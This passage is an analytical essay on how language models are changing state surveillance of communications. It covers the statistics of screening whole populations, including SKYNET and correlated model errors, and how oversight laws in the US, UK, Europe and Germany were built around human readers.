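A few weeks earlier, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wants "access to all models" and has used AI for decades, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. ExecutiveGov reported that he also said the technology will "always require that human to double-, triple-check" what the models produce. It is unclear which outputs this promise covers. If a person had to check the model's note on every message, the agency could read hardly more than it does now.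 If people check only the notes that the model marks as important, nobody checks the messages it dismissed.

The ACLU of Florida lists other publicly known NSA uses of AI, including gathering information on foreign governments, helping with language processing, looking for threats on computer networks and monitoring the agency's own analysts. It adds that people outside the agency know little more than this. "AI" in such a list can mean anything from a phonetic search tool to a chatbot.

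In May 2024 the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, told the Associated Press that thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies were already using Osiris, a chatbot built by the CIA. Osiris summarised publicly or commercially available material and answered questions about it, so it was not a signals intelligence tool. Mulchandani would not say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks. Fortune (2024) reported concern about how to protect the privacy of Americans whose data might be embedded in a language model. This problem is more serious when an agency trains a model on private calls.

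In September 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, wrote in the *Financial Times* that their services were using generative AI to summarise material and help find important information in large amounts of data. This is the clearest official statement of routine use by a British agency. But both services mainly recruit human sources, and their chiefs did not mention intercepted communications. GCHQ's chief data scientist had discussed in print what language models might do for analysts, but not which tools GCHQ uses. +972 Magazine reported that British agencies were developing their own models. Former British and American security officials told the reporters that Israel was taking greater risks than either country in using AI for intelligence analysis.

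Some accounts of American surveillance rely on inference from what agencies are able to do. Just Security observes that foreign intelligence programmes collect enormous quantities of Americans' communications, and that the government does not call this "mass domestic surveillance" because Americans are not the targets. An agency with access to good models could use them to search these communications. That possibility is a good reason to ask what the rules allow, but it is not evidence that any agency has done such a search.

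### China

Most of the public evidence from China concerns censorship and policing. Censors remove posts from platforms, and the police use records and cameras as well as messages. Neither activity necessarily involves intercepting private communications, although China's security services can get those from domestic companies. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, examines both activities using procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements.

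The researchers found that AI censorship systems scan huge volumes of posts and delete banned material within seconds. More than 100 job advertisements for censors suggest that these systems still need people to supply political and cultural judgement. The researchers also identified iFlyTek as a major supplier of systems based on language models to the police, courts and prisons.

In the finding closest to signals intelligence, Ryan and colleagues report that the Chinese government is developing software to analyse public sentiment in the minority languages Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and has begun testing it in some cases. The stated purpose is to monitor and control communications in those languages, including video and audio. The state is paying for the work because commercial models such as DeepSeek cannot do this well enough and companies have little reason to spend money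 on such small markets. This explanation fits Korean less well, since it has about 80 million speakers and plenty of text online. Unit 8200 had the same problem with spoken Arabic and also built its own model, so poor performance in a less common language protects its speakers only until a government pays for a better model.

In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that a security researcher had found a dataset of 133,000 examples of text on an unsecured server, apparently for a language model meant to flag sensitive material. The examples included a complaint about rural poverty and another about police officers extorting money from businesses. The dataset also contained instructions for the model and mentioned "public opinion work", which suggests that it was intended for censorship or propaganda. Its owner is unknown.

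OpenAI can see what customers ask its models to do, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, its October 2025 threat report, describes accounts it banned. One user, possibly in China, wanted help with plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan Facebook, X and other platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user claimed to be working for a government client. OpenAI could not verify whether any Chinese government body had used the tool, and its own model had not done any of the monitoring.

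A second user, probably connected to a government entity, asked ChatGPT for help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The Washington Times (2025) reported that the system would compare transport bookings with police records to detect travel by particular Uyghurs. A database could do that matching without a language model. Because the user asked only for help with the proposal, the case is poor evidence that China has such a system, though it is good evidence that somebody wanted one.

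### The missing figures

No agency has published how much more it reads since introducing a language model. Under PRESTON, staff viewed 3% of items. A similar figure would help only if it covered the periods before and after an agency introduced a model, and gave separate counts for the messages the model processed and those a person opened. Even then, it would not show whether the extra reading led to better reports or just more of them.

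The sources on Unit 8200 come closest to showing how much language models changed surveillance. They said that arrests increased, but gave no numbers. The size of the archive in the Netherlands measures only storage, and Microsoft's investigators never opened the archive. Imbordino talked about triaging "so much more" without saying how much the NSA triages today.

The public record is also uneven between countries. Unit 8200 looks far ahead of other agencies partly because people who worked with it talked to journalists. Agencies whose staff have not talked could be doing the same things, or much less.

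## Errors when whole populations are screened

Screening means applying the same test to everyone in a population. A false positive is an innocent person or message that the test flags, and a false negative is a plotter it misses. The base rate is the share of the population that has the trait the agency is looking for. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate test flags mostly innocent people.

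Suppose a country of 50 million people contains 500 plotters, a base rate of one in 100,000. A test catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

- It flags 450 plotters and misses 50.
- It also flags 0.1% of the other 49,999,500 people, or about 50,000.
- Of roughly 50,450 people flagged, 450 are plotters. That is 0.9%, or one in 112.

The test classifies 99.9% of the population correctly, but more than 99% of the people it flags are innocent. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag only one in every 111,000 innocent people.

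The example assumes one test per person, but an agency that tests every message has many more chances to be wrong. If each person sends 50 messages a day and the test wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent messages at random, 78% of innocent people will have at least one message flagged within a month.

Requiring several suspicious signs at once reduces false alarms less than one might expect if any combination of signs counts. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that monitors 1,000 attributes, such as places visited and purchases made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 particular attributes is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁴. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people, because each person matches five on average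 by chance. Raising the threshold to 20 would reduce that number to less than one, but the system would then miss every plotter who matched only 15 to 19.

Pollanen also shows that when an agency watches one group more closely, that group's innocent members face a much higher risk of false suspicion. If they match an average of ten attributes by chance instead of five, their risk of reaching 15 matches rises from 0.02% to 8%, making false suspicion about 370 times as likely.

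### SKYNET

The NSA's SKYNET programme is a well-documented attempt to find a few people by screening a population's phone metadata. It did not use a language model. The leaked slides, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), describe a search for couriers who served al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The software scanned about 55 million selectors (phone or SIM identifiers) that were seen in Pakistan and had not travelled beyond Pakistan and Afghanistan. News reports often describe these as 55 million people, but one person can have several phones or SIM cards.

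SKYNET compared 80 features of how each phone made calls and travelled, rather than using contact chaining. Companion slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* list some of the behaviour that interested the agency, such as only receiving calls, often swapping SIM cards or handsets, and frequently switching the phone off.

The best-performing classifier was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees built from random parts of the data. Each tree uses a series of tests, such as whether a phone makes fewer than two calls a day, to classify the phone as a courier's or not. The team had only seven known courier phones, each a pairing of a phone number and a SIM card. It trained the classifier to distinguish six of them from 100,000 random Pakistani phones, which it assumed were innocent, then checked whether the classifier could find the seventh. It repeated this until each of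 the seven had been left out once.

| Method | Innocent phones wrongly flagged, if half the couriers are missed | The same rate applied to 55 million phones | Existing NSA targets in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 (expected) |
| Random forest trained on known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest with extra phones from intelligence reports on couriers | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

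Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives a figure of 99,000 false positives, which matches the slides but leaves out the improved version of the classifier. The lower figure for that version is also uncertain. Its rate of 0.008% means eight phones out of 100,000, and "half the couriers" means three or four phones out of seven. If the classifier found four, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

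Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told reporters that there were too few known terrorists to train or test the model, and that the assessment would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for both. The slides partly address the second objection, since they show that the team left each courier out of the training data before testing on it. They do not make clear whether it did the same with the innocent phones. If it didn't, the classifier had already learned not to flag those phones, and the false-alarm rate would look too low. Ball was milder in SC Magazine, where he called random forests a good algorithm but said the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative. That criticism seems fair, since seven phones serving the same leadership may share patterns of use that other couriers' phones lack.

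The NSA's other evidence was that it was already targeting 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, about 33 times as many as random selection would produce. This shows that the classifier could find phones that interested the agency, but their owners may not have been couriers, because the agency could have been wrong about its targets.

On one SKYNET slide, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The Intercept (2015) reported that the slide gave Zaidan's terrorist watch-list number and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda. He denied it and said that his work required interviewing key people in the region, according to the Deccan Herald. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2015) objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. A reporter who interviews militant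 leaders may well travel like one of their couriers, so SKYNET could have measured Zaidan's movements perfectly and still led an analyst to the wrong conclusion.

The slides call the results preliminary and don't show what the NSA did with them. Some critics feared that SKYNET was choosing targets for drone strikes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it much more likely that people used such analysis as one of several sources. Even then, it is unclear how much weight they gave it.

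### A second machine review

Language models don't need examples such as seven couriers to learn from, because an analyst can describe what to look for. But an agency still needs real plots to measure how many a model misses, and it has few of those. A more accurate model can flag a smaller share of innocent people and catch a larger share of plotters, but it doesn't change the proportion of plotters in the population.

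Having a second model check everything the first one flagged might do both jobs better. If the second model is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it will keep 90% of the 450 plotters, or 405, and 0.1% of the 50,000 innocent people, or 50. Nearly nine out of ten remaining flags would then be correct.

In practice, models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When false positives are as rare as in the example, a correlation of 0.56 means the second model repeats about 56% of the first model's false positives.

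| Second review | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 50,000 | 0.9% |
| Errors independent | 405 | 50 | 89% |
| Errors correlated at 0.1 | 410 | 5,000 | 7.5% |
| Errors correlated at 0.56 | 430 | 28,000 | 1.5% |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit. The 0.56 comes from a different task with far more errors, so the true figure for spotting plotters could be much lower or higher. Shared errors are common, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, which is a problem for an agency that wants to pair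 the two best.

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. A small model would therefore repeat fewer of a leading model's mistakes, but it would make many more of its own and could discard many real plotters.

Two-stage review can still make flags more accurate. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested ways of finding signs of psychological risk in conversations with chatbots. A language model working alone was right in 88.4% of the cases it flagged. When a simpler classifier chose which cases the model would judge, this rose to 96.6%. The researchers checked only flagged cases, so they could not measure how many real cases either method missed.

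Part of the problem is that some texts would mislead any reader. If plotters call a bombing a wedding, for example, the most sensible reading is that somebody is getting married, because real weddings vastly outnumber bombings. A hundred models would probably all read it that way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also erred in the same places as decision models, which choose from fixed answers instead of writing text.

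### Inventing and misreading

Many public tests of "hallucination" ask a model factual questions without giving it a document, so they measure how often it makes up an answer when its memory fails. An agency screening messages gives the model the text, so misreading is a greater concern.

*Beyond Fluency* (2026) tested four leading models on 31 prompts about the Saudi dialect, including idioms and culturally specific expressions. Experts counted 466 errors, of which they classed only 11.2% as outright hallucinations and 37.3% as "ambiguous framing." The models more often distorted a speaker's tone or lost a nuance than stated something false. An analyst may need that nuance to tell whether a remark is a threat or a grumble.

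Dialect reduces accuracy on simpler tasks too. Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Jev on Arabic*, gave a decision model called Jev the same questions in standard Arabic and in dialects. Its accuracy was between 0.35 and 7.94 percentage points lower in dialect, depending on the dataset. A gap of a few points may not matter to someone using a chatbot, but small differences matter more when a whole population is screened. If a model wrongly flags 0.2% of dialect speakers instead of 0.1%, they are twice as likely to come under false suspicion.

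Language models are among the best programs for detecting sarcasm, according to *RAM-SD* (2026), but their answers depend on how the question is worded, and they still handle cultural nuance poorly. *The Register Gap* (2026) notes that Nigerians may signal sarcasm just by switching from standard English to Pidgin, and that the usual tests don't cover this signal. A government looking for critics could mistake a sarcastic tribute to the governor for praise.

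There is little direct evidence on how well language models detect threats. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) found only a few earlier studies on detecting life-threatening language. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of models flagging texts that were safe under the paper's criteria and missing hostile texts that contained no standard threat wording. In one text counted as missed, the writer blames migration for social disorder and wishes people had stayed where they were. Many readers would call that an offensive opinion rather than a threat, so whether a model that misses it has made a mistake depends on what the agency told it to find.

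### Analysts who trust the machine

The usual safeguard is to have a person check each flag. EU law requires this when police screen airline passengers' records. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate that a 99.9% accurate system would still produce 500,000 false positives a year in the EU.

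In the example of 50 million people, suppose human checkers confirm every real plotter and clear 95% of the innocent people the machine flagged. They wrongly confirm 2,500 people, more than five for every plotter. If they trust the machine more and clear only 80%, they wrongly confirm 10,000.

Language models may encourage such trust because they produce fluent explanations of why someone is suspicious. Just Security warns that analysts may trust confident, reasoned output too much even when the evidence behind it is weak. Nicholas Clark, a former intelligence officer in US special operations, makes a similar case in CTC Sentinel (2025). He cites an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed the least brain activity and increasingly copied and pasted. He also complains that model output usually doesn't include a level of certainty, and he wants analysts to learn more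 about probability. These concerns are reasonable, but neither article reports an experiment on intelligence analysts at work.

Over-reliance can also be hard to detect. *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping*, a post on the technology policy blog of Princeton's CITP, suggests that agencies could learn their false positive rate from experience. A reader objected that they would learn only which messages still looked suspicious after somebody examined them. An analyst who is sure the machine is right will probably find something that seems to confirm its result.

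### Can a poor screen still rank leads?

Schneier has long argued that mass screening for terrorists fails because terrorists are so rare. *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* calls tests for such rare events useless because false positives vastly outnumber true ones. Its example has 111 false positives for every plotter. The Wall Street Journal reported an estimate of about 10,000, and Munk (2017) is titled *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*. The figures differ so much because they depend on how rare plotters are and how good the test is, and nobody knows either very well.

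The best reply is that an agency can investigate flagged people further before arresting anyone. Someone flagged in the example is 900 times as likely to be a plotter as someone picked at random. Fifty thousand names are too many to put under close surveillance, but the agency could compare them with other records. If 60% of the plotters and one in 1,000 of the innocent people had recently bought bomb-making chemicals, the list would shrink to 270 plotters and 50 others. This works only if the purchases are unrelated to whatever caused the false flags. If the model had flagged farmers for discussing fertiliser, many of them would also have bought some, so more innocent people would stay on the list.

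An agency can also make the test stricter and accept more misses, as CITP's post points out. The post calls it reasonable for police to listen to ten innocent conversations if the eleventh could stop a serious crime. The test in the example would have to wrongly flag about a tenth as many people to meet that standard. CITP also proposes testing a classifier by counting how many ordinary messages it flags, then running it on messages known to be criminal.

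The count would quickly expose a hopeless system, but it could not fully show how well a better one predicted attacks. As Just Security notes, if someone the model flagged never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong, or something may have stopped the attack.

The base-rate argument is a good reason not to treat a flag as proof, but it does not show that screening is useless for deciding whom to look at next. Even a useful ranking puts tens of thousands of innocent people under some suspicion, and an agency gains little from it unless it can check its leads against independent evidence.

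### When the thing sought is common

The argument is much weaker when a government is looking for something common. The next table shows the results of the same test on the same 50 million people.

| People sought | Number in the population | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 500 | 450 | 50,000 | 0.9% |
| Members of a banned movement | 50,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 | 47% |
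| Critics of the government | 5 million | 4.5 million | 45,000 | 99% |

A test that is nearly always wrong when it flags a plotter is nearly always right when it flags a critic, because critics are far more common. Even a much less accurate test, one that wrongly flagged 5% of people who weren't critics, would still be useful, since two thirds of its flags would be right. Missing some sarcasm, or a tenth of the critics, hardly matters to a government that wants to know which towns are angry or needs a few thousand names. Screening a whole population is therefore a much better way to find complaints, like the one about the well, than to find plots.

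The argument also assumes that the people using the system care about false positives, and the public may not insist that they do. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated that they would accept a false positive rate of 14.7% for air travel. In a country of 50 million, that rate would wrongly flag more than seven million innocent people. Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities, and the researchers suggest that people may find it hard to take harm to others into account.

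A government that can punish people without a trial has even less reason to care about mistaken flags, as the sources on Unit 8200 suggested when they described arrests on vague suspicion. Police who raid a suspected bomber's home and find no bomb have some reason to doubt the flag, but when an official quietly refuses someone a passport for supposedly criticising the governor, nothing may later reveal the mistake.

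## The oversight rules written for earlier machines

Surveillance rules have to define when surveillance begins and who must approve it. It could begin when a machine copies a message, when a search term selects it, or when a person opens it. For most of the twentieth century, the choice made little difference to most senders, because a message seldom had consequences for them until somebody read it.

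### Thirty years without a judge

From August 1945 to May 1975, the NSA and its predecessors received copies of international telegrams from American telegraph companies, in an operation codenamed SHAMROCK. The agencies never obtained a warrant. *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a 1976 report by the Senate's Church Committee, calls it probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans.

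SHAMROCK continued wartime censorship. In 1945 Army officers asked RCA, ITT and Western Union to keep handing over foreign governments' telegrams. The companies' lawyers advised against it, but the executives agreed once they believed the attorney general would protect them. In 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, assured ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that his assurance could not bind later officeholders. In 1948 Forrestal's office asked Congress to legalise the arrangement but dropped the attempt rather than have the Senate debate it openly, and SHAMROCK continued until 1975.

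At first, staff sorted microfilm and paper tape by hand to find the foreign messages. In the 1960s RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape, which a computer could sort, so the NSA could also pick out telegrams that mentioned particular Americans. In the last few years of the programme, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

*Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (Snider, 1999) describes how the agency explained its collection of telegrams to the committee's staff. A courier took the train to New York every day and returned with the previous day's telegrams on tape. The tapes included Americans' telegrams, but the NSA's briefer said that in practice nobody looked at them: "We're too busy just keeping up with the real stuff." In 1975, an official was already citing the shortage of analysts' time as a protection. That shortage did not protect people whose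 names were on a list. Louis Tordella, the NSA's former deputy director, told Snider that the agency had used Americans' names to select messages in a few cases.

In October 1967 the Army asked the NSA to look for signs that foreigners were influencing American peace and Black Power groups. In 1969 the NSA gave the programme a codename, MINARET, and told staff to keep the agency's name off the reports. By 1973 the "watch list" for civil disturbances had included about 1,200 American names, some 950 of them from the FBI. They belonged to radicals, celebrities and ordinary protesters. The NSA also collected messages that only mentioned a listed person or group, including one about a peace concert and another that mentioned a senator's wife.

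The surviving records show that the NSA sent out about 2,000 reports based on American names, including those on a separate list of suspected drug traffickers. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the dissidents or control over them.

MINARET depended on people to choose the names and read the messages, which kept it small. At its height in early 1973 it had 600 American names, but nobody outside the executive branch had to approve any of them. The interagency board that normally set the NSA's tasks never discussed the names. The NSA's general counsel told the committee that no statute limited the agency's signals intelligence, and that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, did not apply when the agency intercepted Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence. Congress was not checking either. When Snider visited the two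 Senate committees that funded the NSA, each had one staff member cleared to know about the agency, and neither of them had heard of anything worrying.

The NSA argued that it had picked these messages out of international traffic it was already monitoring for foreign intelligence. The committee accepted this, except for some telephone links to South America that the agency had monitored for drug investigators. The NSA's director, Lew Allen, also told the committee that the agency's work had prevented a major terrorist act in the United States and stopped some large drug shipments.

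The watch lists of Americans ended in 1973. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security, and the NSA feared that criminal trials would expose its methods. The Church Committee pointed out that ending the lists was only an administrative decision, which the executive branch could reverse at any time.

### The 1978 Act and its court

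Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a special court that meets in secret. To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government now generally had to show a judge probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Both houses also set up permanent intelligence committees.

The Act applies only to "electronic surveillance" as it defines the term. NSA's *Legal Compliance and U.S. Persons Minimization Procedures* (2011), an internal directive better known as USSID 18, paraphrases the definition. The definition covers communications taken from a wire inside the United States if at least one party is there, and communications to or from a "particular, known" American whom the agency is deliberately targeting. Otherwise, it covers radio communications only if everyone taking part is in the United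 States.

The distinction between wire and radio mattered because many international calls in 1978 travelled by satellite, which counts as radio. Looking for a named American inside the country, as the NSA had done under MINARET, now required a judge's approval, but running a list of ordinary words over an international satellite link did not.

A judge's approval is a safeguard only if somebody has first chosen a target. A court can ask whether there is probable cause to suspect a particular person, but it can't sensibly ask that about everyone whose messages contain the word "detonator".

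### When a message counts as "collected"

Much of the NSA's remaining work falls under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in December 1981, and no judge supervises that work. The order lets an agency collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the agency's head issues and the attorney general approves. It also allows bulk collection abroad. Under one such programme, SOMALGET, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security.

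Many of the protections for Americans begin only when the NSA "collects" information. In 1982 the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, ruled that information is collected only when an employee has received it for use in official duties, and that electronic data must also be in intelligible form. According to a handbook reported on by The Intercept (2014), defence intelligence staff should not be misled by the usual definition of collecting, which is just gathering. Under the rules, collecting meant "gathering, plus" some act towards using the information.

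The NSA directive defines collection differently, as deliberately "tasking" or selecting identified communications for further processing in order to report them or keep them on file. Selection means putting a term, such as a phone number or email address, into a "computer scan dictionary" or a scanning guide for human readers.

In 2016 the Defense Department changed its definition of collection, and information now counts as collected as soon as one of the department's intelligence agencies receives it. Kris (2021), in *The NSA’s New SIGINT Annex*, reads the new definition as exempting data the agency discards, but only if the processing was momentary, as when a program inspects internet traffic while it passes.

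Suppose an American emails a cousin in Lahore in Urdu. On Monday the NSA copies the email from a cable abroad and stores it with millions of others. On Tuesday a search term picks it out. On Wednesday a program translates it and files a one-line summary. On Thursday an analyst opens it.

| Definition | When the agency has "collected" the email |
|---|---|
| Everyday usage | Monday |
| Department of Defense, 1982 | Thursday |
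| NSA, 2011 | Tuesday |
| Defense Department manual, 2016 | Monday |

(A lawyer might argue for Wednesday under the 1982 definition, since the translation made the email intelligible, but no employee had yet received it for use.)

If nobody had opened the email on Thursday, the agency would never have collected it under a strict reading of the 1982 definition, even though it held a translation and a summary. In 1982 this gap was narrow, because a program could do little more with an email than match and count words. The 2016 definition largely closes it. The National Research Council, in its study of bulk collection, had also put the start of collection earlier. It counted extracting, filtering and storing a signal as collection, and noted that the NSA defined the word differently.

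However, the rules still depend on human reading at a later stage. In January 2021 the NSA released a new annex to the Defense Department's manual, replacing the agency's main procedures from 1988. The annex lets the agency process raw intercepts to prepare them for analysis, for example by tagging them or converting them into readable form. Kris explains that the querying rules apply during this processing if the agency retrieves the contents of communications "for human inspection". This distinction made sense when programs prepared messages and people read them.

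USSID 18 also protects Americans by controlling the list of search terms. Staff may use a term that is likely to bring in Americans' communications only if they have reason to believe it will produce foreign intelligence. They must design such terms to exclude as many irrelevant messages as practicable, and a senior official must review the terms every year. These safeguards depend on people choosing the terms and on the list being short enough to review.

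The directive also uses the keyword filter to protect privacy. If a radio channel has one end in the United States, the NSA generally has to run its traffic through a scan dictionary, unless only a foreign power uses the channel. Staff may sample a channel without the filter to find out whether it is worth monitoring, but normally for no more than two hours. The filter protected people because it passed on only the messages that matched a term and extracted nothing from the rest, whereas an operator listening to the whole channel might have learned a good deal.

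The remaining rules cover what happens after selection. The NSA may generally keep Americans' unencrypted communications for five years, and it has to mask most of their names in its reports. Someone has to notice that a message concerns an American, decide whether the name is needed to understand it, and leave the name out of the report if it isn't. According to Kris, the 2021 annex allows the director to keep raw intercepts for up to 20 more years after explaining the decision to Congress. The annex also exempts contact chaining from its limits on searching for Americans.

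These rules gave foreigners little protection until 2014, when President Obama extended some of the protections to them. President Biden went further in an October 2022 order. The NSA's rules for carrying out that order (NSA, 2023) require surveillance to be proportionate to the intelligence priority behind it, taking into account the privacy of everyone affected, whatever their nationality. NSA officials judge whether surveillance is proportionate, mostly for whole collection activities rather than single messages.

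### Section 702

In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to the 1978 Act. It allows the NSA to obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without persuading a judge that each foreigner is a spy or a terrorist. It works in five steps:

1. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of foreign intelligence they want. The court reviews the procedures for targeting, minimisation and querying.
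2. An NSA analyst chooses a foreigner believed to be abroad who is likely to have that intelligence, and enters an identifier such as an email address.
3. An American company hands over communications linked to the identifier, including any with Americans.
4. The minimisation procedures limit how long the agencies may keep what they learn about Americans, and with whom they may share it.
5. Under the querying procedures, officials may search the stored communications, including by an American's name or email address.

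The judge approves the method, and an analyst chooses the targets. According to Just Security, there were nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, so reviewing each one in court would be a very large job. The targeting rules assume that a person can give a reason for every identifier, and the querying rules assume that someone types a search term, which the system records so that an auditor can later ask why the search was run.

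The FBI broke the querying rules on a large scale. Just Security reports that the FBI searched for information about Americans millions of times in databases that included Section 702 communications, and that the court called its violations "persistent and widespread". The FBI looked up people arrested during protests and, in one batch of searches, more than 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign.

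The government then tightened the system. FBI staff had to choose deliberately to include Section 702 material in a search, and needed a lawyer's approval for large batches. By the government's own count, the FBI's searches for Americans fell from about three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. Such a steep fall suggests that many of the earlier searches had been unnecessary. (Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, although surveillance continues under earlier court approvals.)

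### Britain's minister and judge

Under Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, a minister could authorise bulk interception without a judge's approval. The warrant covered communications with at least one end outside the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man, and came with a certificate describing the material staff could examine. Its descriptions could be as broad as material providing intelligence on terrorism.

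The 2000 Act allowed GCHQ to collect a great deal of material and put its main restrictions on reading it. Material could be "read, looked at or listened to" only if it fell within the certificate. GCHQ could not normally select it using a factor that referred to someone known to be in Britain, such as an email address, to find that person's communications. The Act's main safeguard refers to human readers, because it covers reading, looking and listening by "the persons to whom it becomes available".

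The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 added a "double lock". A minister must decide that a bulk warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. The warrant lists the purposes for which staff may select material for examination but not the search terms, which analysts choose later. To examine the content of messages by searching for someone known to be in Britain, the agency needs a separate warrant with the same two approvals.

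In this respect British law is stricter than the American rules on querying Section 702 data, which have generally let officials search for an American without a judge's approval. But the British judge considers a purpose, such as counterterrorism, and relies on analysts to choose sensible searches for it and record why each is justified.

### The European and German courts

In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the older British law in the *Big Brother Watch* case. It divided bulk interception into four stages:

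- intercepting communications and storing them at first
- applying selectors to them
- examination of the selected material by analysts
- keeping and using the final product, including sharing it

The court held that the right to privacy applies at every stage and that the intrusion grows with each one. It did not consider the intrusion especially serious when an agency intercepted communications and immediately discarded them. In its view, safeguards mattered most at the end, when an analyst examined what somebody had written or the agency analysed information about a particular person.

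On this reasoning, bulk interception can be lawful if independent safeguards cover it from beginning to end. The 2000 Act failed because no independent body approved the warrants, the applications did not state the categories of selectors, and staff did not need prior internal approval for selectors tied to an identifiable person. The 2016 Act had already dealt with the first failing. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque thought the majority had been far too lenient in accepting bulk interception at all.

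The court's ranking is persuasive for the systems it was considering. A selector only detects whether a message matches, so the intrusion increases sharply when an analyst, who can understand the message, opens it. The ranking depends on messages being understood only at the stage when a person examines them.

In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution's protection of private communications extends to foreigners abroad. Reporters Without Borders and several journalists had challenged a law on how the foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepted those communications. The government had argued that the protection did not cover foreigners abroad, but the court held that the constitution binds the German state wherever it acts.

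Under German constitutional law, too, the intrusion begins when the BND records a communication, even if nobody reads it. The law exempts messages that equipment picks up only for technical reasons, then automatically sorts out and deletes at once without a trace.

The court held that bulk interception could be justified by its importance to foreign policy and security. It required limits on the volume and purposes of interception, protection for journalists and lawyers, and continuous review by an independent body with powers like a court's. Parliament responded in 2021 by creating the Independent Control Council, which draws on senior federal judges, and by capping the BND's bulk collection at 30% of the capacity of the world's telecommunications networks, a limit the service is unlikely to reach.

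Some of the German safeguards still rely on a human reader. Software can recognise a journalist's phone number if the agency has it on a list, but until recently only a person could tell that an unlisted caller was confiding in a lawyer or discussing an intimate matter. The court did anticipate part of the problem, saying that the law might need to include requirements for algorithms so that independent overseers could follow how they worked.

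### How well the rules worked

The agencies can reasonably argue that these rules worked. They could not avoid collecting innocent people's messages, so they controlled who could search and read them. If a machine found no match and discarded a message, nobody learned what it said. When a person searched the messages, the agency could require a reason, keep a record and check it later. For most people, this was a more useful protection than a judge's signature on a very general warrant.

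Some evidence supports the earlier oversight rules. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found the bulk phone records programme unlawful, reviewed Section 702 in 2014 and found no evidence of deliberate attempts to get around its limits. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had intentionally misused signals intelligence. Several had spied on partners or former partners.

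The NSA also has far more people responsible for compliance than it did in the 1970s. Kris notes that the law has required it to have a director of compliance since 2010, that it has a civil liberties office, and that the 2021 annex requires audits of collection, access, queries, retention and sharing. Kris, who has served on an NSA advisory board and is broadly sympathetic to the agency, saw nothing in the annex to suggest that anyone was politicising intelligence, but the annex is public apart from redactions, so critics can check most of Kris's reading.

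The 12 cases include only people the agency caught, so the number is less reassuring than it looks. Several came to light because employees admitted what they had done, some during polygraph tests. The number also excludes mistakes and poor judgement, which probably affect more people than jealous employees do.

The rules also failed when the president chose not to follow them. After September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without orders from the court that the 1978 Act had created. Because the president had authorised it, nobody had to trick an analyst or alter a log. The interception continued without court orders until January 2007, when the government brought the surveillance under the court's authority.

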